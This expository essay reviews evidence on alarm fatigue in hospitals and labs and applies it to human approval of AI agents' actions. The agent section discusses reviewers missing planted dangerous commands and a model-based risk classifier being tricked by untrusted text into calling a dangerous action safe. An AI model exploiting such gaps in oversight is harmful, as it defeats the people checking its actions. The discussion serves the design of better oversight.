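When a hospital removes the alerts that people always override, its override rate will fall even if nobody changes their behavior. The useful comparison is therefore between responses to the remaining alerts before and after the removal.

*Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 2.4 million medication alerts over three years at a children's hospital. In three rounds, the hospital switched off drug-interaction rules that it judged clinically irrelevant. Pharmacists' alerts fell from 58.7 to 25.1 per 100 orders, and prescribers' alerts fell from 19.7 to 15.1. For interaction alerts that the hospital had left unchanged, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93.1% to 85.7%, so the share they did not override doubled, from about 7% to 14%. Pharmacists also chose "cancel" more often.

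Simpao and colleagues suggest that pharmacists had more attention for the relevant alerts. This is plausible, but the pharmacists may also have distrusted the alerts less because a larger share was now worth reading. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes during those three years may have contributed. Serious medication safety events became less frequent, and staff reported none connected to the retired rules.

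Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, an adult hospital in Baltimore, had less success when it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014 and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off any alert dropped from 25.6% to 16.0%. The table covers orders that produced exactly one alert, so it is clear which alert the clinician was responding to.

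| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but removing the intermediate alerts may account for this without any change in clinicians' behavior. If clinicians had always accepted 175 of about 4,461 severe alerts (3.9%), the other 223 acceptances would have come from about 14,756 intermediate alerts (1.5%). Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9%. The hospital's records did not distinguish the two severities before the change, so this explanation cannot be checked.

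The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital had not changed them. Responses to them did not improve. However, the orders may differ between the two periods, because some that counted in the later period would also have carried an interaction alert in the earlier one and been excluded.

The children's hospital may have done better because its committee picked out irrelevant rules, while Bayview removed a whole severity class and kept many poor alerts. After the change, 77% of Bayview's single alerts were for duplicate drugs, and that rule made no exception for drugs that doctors commonly reorder more than once a day. Clinicians there still had good reason to click "override" by reflex. The children's hospital result also came from pharmacists, whose job is to check orders, while most of the Bayview staff were trying to finish writing them. One success and one near-failure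 are too few to predict how much the next hospital would benefit.

### Trials with bedside monitors

In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found eight studies of ways to reduce monitor alarms. They judged the methods by how many alarms remained, and called wider limits, alarm delays and more frequent electrode changes "promising but still unproven". In one randomized trial, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. A 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but would have delayed detection of some sudden, severe drops.

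The gain in response time may also be modest. On one adult ward that Paine and colleagues describe, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. Even if the number of alarms caused the whole difference, reducing the first group's alarms to the second group's level would save about 12 seconds per response.

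Later work still relies heavily on alarm counts. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of recent studies, includes one in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% reduced nonactionable alarms by 43%. HealthManagement.org's *Study: Alarm Fatigue in an ICU* reports that alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day after an American transplant and cardiac unit changed its monitors' default settings and trained its nurses. The nurses' attitudes to alarms were about the same afterward, and the project's own paper is titled *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*.

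Three studies measured response. In the Iranian intensive care unit, where Yousefinya and colleagues ran workshops on electrode care and alarm settings, false alarms fell by 54% and the average response time fell from 51.9 to 30.8 seconds. The longest wait fell from 17.3 minutes to 1.6, but this explains little of the improvement, because the 17.3-minute wait added less than three seconds to the average across the 396 alarms that got a response. The study had no control group, the nurses knew they were being observed, and the second round of observation began only two weeks after the workshops. Nurses had adjusted the settings to the patient for only 14% of alarms, so the training probably worked mostly in other ways.

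An Israeli hospital let nurses set alarm limits themselves instead of waiting for a doctor. According to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, the share of alarms that drew any visible reaction rose from 65% to 69% in the pediatric unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Observers recorded 435 alarms before the change and 288 after it. Even if all of them had come from the pediatric unit, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most nurses still said they felt more confident, so a staff survey is not a reliable measure of whether the change worked.

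The newest of the three, *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026), did have a control group. The researchers put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days and left three other units unchanged. With the checklist, response times fell from 43.0 to 35.2 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 35.5 to 30.1 for medium-priority ones and from 13.0 to 10.0 for the most urgent. Response times in the other units hardly changed.

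This result may be unreliable. All the nurses who had the card worked in the same unit, so anything else that happened there would look like an effect of the card. The control group's figures are also oddly stable. For medium-priority alarms, the average response time was 56.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 24.6, both before and after, and the number of repeated alarms matched to two decimal places. Two separate days of observation should almost never agree so exactly. Fifteen days is also too short to show whether nurses would stop noticing a card that hangs in the same place every day.

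### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either silent or sounding. A graded alarm adds a second threshold, so that weak evidence produces an amber warning and strong evidence a red alarm. The levels show how likely the condition is, not how soon it will do harm. In principle this should help with learned distrust, because the reliable signal no longer looks and sounds the same as the many unreliable ones.

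The clearest tests come from a version of the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used. In the first test, 60 people did arithmetic while a system inspected 100 containers and flagged 68 as possibly faulty. For half of the participants, every flag was a red alarm. For the rest, only 16 flags were red, of which 14 were correct, and the other 52 were amber.

When participants could not check a container, those with the two-state alarm responded to about two thirds of the alarms. Those with the graded alarm responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings. The graded-alarm group made fewer wrong decisions and completed more arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect still occurred in this group, but with the amber warnings, where it did less harm.

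The graded alarm probably did not help people catch more faults. If about 15 of the amber warnings were correct, which fits the settings of a later experiment, the graded group would have repaired 18 or 19 of the 29 faults the system flagged, and the two-state group 19 or 20. The gain was in unnecessary repairs, which would have dropped from about 26 to about 14. That matters in a factory and on a busy ward, but it saves effort more than it improves safety.

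When participants could check the alarms, they checked 92% of both the two-state alarms and the amber warnings, but only 37% of the red ones. Both groups then made equally few mistakes, and the group with graded alarms still did more arithmetic.

The second experiment, with 59 participants and no way to check, compared four systems. Participants knew exactly how often each signal was right.

| System | Signal | Share that were true | What people mostly did |
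|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | Alarm | 43% | Answered some |
| Two-state, higher threshold | Alarm | 69% | Answered nearly all |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 88% | Answered nearly all |
| | Warning | 29% | Answered some |
| Four-stage | Alarm | 88% | Answered nearly all |
| | Stronger warning | 50% | At least half of the people answered nearly all |
| | Weaker warning | 18% | Ignored nearly all |

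The two-state alarm with the higher threshold did best. People who used it missed the fewest faults because everyone who heard it acted on it, even though the alarm itself missed more. The four-stage system was better than the low-threshold alarm at distinguishing faulty containers from sound ones, but the three-stage system was not reliably better. Ten of the 14 people with the four-stage system ignored nearly all of the weaker warnings, in effect raising the threshold themselves.

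This supports grading as a compromise for designers who can't raise the threshold, perhaps because they would be blamed for an event the system missed. It gives weaker support for adding grades when the threshold can be changed. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, far more than in most monitoring jobs, and participants used the systems for only one session. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for a graded alert in their cockpit study, though its levels showed the distance between aircraft rather than the likelihood of a conflict.

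### Making alarms more believable or more urgent

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, tested two ways to raise response without making the alarms more accurate. They told some people that false alarms were rarer than they really were, and made the alarms more urgent for others. Both methods increased how often people responded.

The first method works by deception, and it can lead operators to act against their own interests. Suppose a missed event is four times as bad for an operator as a wasted response, so that answering is worthwhile only when more than 20% of alarms are true. If the real share is 10% and the employer says it is 30%, the operator will answer alarms that would be better ignored. The deception is also unlikely to last where people find out which alarms were true. Participants in laboratory experiments adjust to an alarm's reliability within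 minutes. An operator who discovers the lie also has a reason to doubt the next safety briefing. When operators underestimate how often an alarm is true, employers can restore response honestly by showing them the real figure and recent cases in which answering the alarm mattered.

Making an alarm more urgent is honest if the condition really is urgent, but the effect may wear off. A louder sound or a brighter color gets attention partly because it is unfamiliar, and people soon get used to it. Even the app warnings that kept changing their appearance lost some of their effect in three weeks. Urgency also depends on contrast, so each additional urgent alarm makes the others stand out less. When most alarms have high priority, as at the Milford Haven refinery, operators can't use the label to decide where to look first.

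Boston Medical Center reclassified certain heart-rate alarms as "crisis" alarms, which nurses had to view and act on every time, and stopped using the self-resetting kind. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that audible alarms fell from 12,546 to 1,424 a day. Acting on an alarm the first time presumably prevented many repeats. But because the system required nurses to respond, the figures don't show whether they paid more attention.

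### Breaks, rotation and shift length

Rest helps with tiredness and lost vigilance, and partly with habituation. It should do little for learned distrust, because it doesn't make an unreliable monitor more reliable.

The main evidence for shorter shifts is that the nurses in Philadelphia responded more slowly with each hour of a shift. Tiredness may not be the whole cause, since the work also changes over a shift. In the Istanbul study, which also supports shorter hours, Topçu and colleagues found that each additional weekly working hour was associated with 4% lower odds that a nurse's alarm management improved. For ten additional hours, the odds would be about a third lower, but the estimate is imprecise, and the reduction per hour could be as small as 1%.

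Shorter stints are not always better. The airport officers who inspected X-ray images for up to 60 minutes maintained their hit rate unless images came quickly, so slowing the belt might have helped them as much as a break. Handing over also has a drawback, because the next person may not yet know the patients.

For people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose but do not test enforced breaks, shifts that divide long-running tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Doing the task without AI should also preserve the skill needed to judge the agent's work, which a break would not do. An organization could check whether its reviewers need rest by giving them a day away from approvals. If they then catch more planted errors of every kind, they were probably tired or habituated. If they are alert to everything except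 one type of request that has never turned out to matter, more rest is unlikely to help.

### Asking less often about an agent's work

Sending only an agent's consequential actions for approval is the equivalent of retiring irrelevant drug alerts. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, proposes letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should ultimately determine which tier applies, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be tricked into calling a dangerous action safe. A reviewer may approve a routine operation once for all future cases, but only for a specific command or resource. AWS warns that approving a whole type of operation this way effectively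 removes the human from it.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and selective approval sends 100 to a reviewer, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Compared with reviewing every action, the reviewer has a tenth of the work, and the share of requests that deserve refusal rises from 1% to 9%. One dangerous action goes through unreviewed, so selective approval stops more dangerous actions overall only if the reviewer's chance of catching each of the other 9 rises by a factor of more than 10/9, or about 11%.

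Reviewers may catch very few dangerous actions to begin with. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and 5% late in one. At those rates, a reviewer who sees every action would catch about 0.5 of the 10 dangerous ones, and a reviewer who sees only the selected actions would catch at most about 1.5. Selective approval could triple the number caught and still let more than eight through. The reviewer also needs enough information to decide. AWS recommends showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences next to the proposed action.

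In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this helps people judge related actions better. It also interrupts them less. It suits edits to a draft or a copy of the code, which the reviewer can still reject, but not a payment or an email that has already gone out. The pull requests on GitHub were batches of this kind, yet approvals still rose over seven months, so batching alone doesn't stop whatever causes the drift.

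Neither AWS nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial of selective approval or batch review. Some selection does better in Turan's simulation, but only because Turan assumes that reviewers tire. Anthropic's experiment compared human approval with an AI model, not with selective or batched approval. There is more evidence for planting known errors, but mainly as a way to measure attention. Researchers could run a simple trial by randomly assigning reviewers to approve every action, selected actions or finished batches, and planting the same dangerous actions in all three groups.

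### A worked decision

Suppose a clinician receives 400 reminders a month about recommended care. The clinician's acceptance rate has fallen from 20% to 15% in a year. The clinician still passes the known-answer tests, and repeats of the same reminder for the same patient have doubled from 60 a month to 120.

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| First-time reminders | 340, 22% accepted | 280, 18% accepted |
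| Repeats | 60, 8% accepted | 120, 8% accepted |
| All reminders | 20% accepted | 15% accepted |

The passed tests make lost skill or severe tiredness unlikely, so retraining and time off can wait. The obvious possible cause is the rise in repeated reminders. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was about 10% lower for every five-point rise in the share of repeats, so a rise from 15% to 30% would predict a fall in acceptance from 20% to about 14.6%. Their figure comes from comparing different clinicians, so it can't prove the cause here, but the predicted fall is the right size. The larger share of repeats would by itself have lowered overall acceptance to 17.8%, and the rest of the fall comes from acceptance of first-time reminders dropping from 22% to 18%.

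The first change should be to stop repeating reminders the clinician has already answered, unless something about the patient has changed or the action is overdue. Everything else, including the threshold, wording and roster, should stay the same for now so that any improvement can be traced to this change.

Overall acceptance will rise from 15% to 18% as soon as the repeats disappear, even if the clinician behaves as before, so that rise is not evidence of success. The change has worked if acceptance of first-time reminders climbs from 18% back toward 22% and the clinician still passes the known-answer tests. Detecting this reliably takes about 1,560 first-time reminders before the change and as many after it, which for one clinician means more than five months for each period. Ten clinicians with the same problem would produce enough for each period in under three weeks. Removing the repeats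 for five of them first, chosen at random, would provide a control group but take about twice as long.

If first-time acceptance stays at 18%, the next step is to review a sample of the first-time reminders the clinician turned down. If most of those refusals were correct, the reminders need fixing and the clinician's behavior doesn't need to change.
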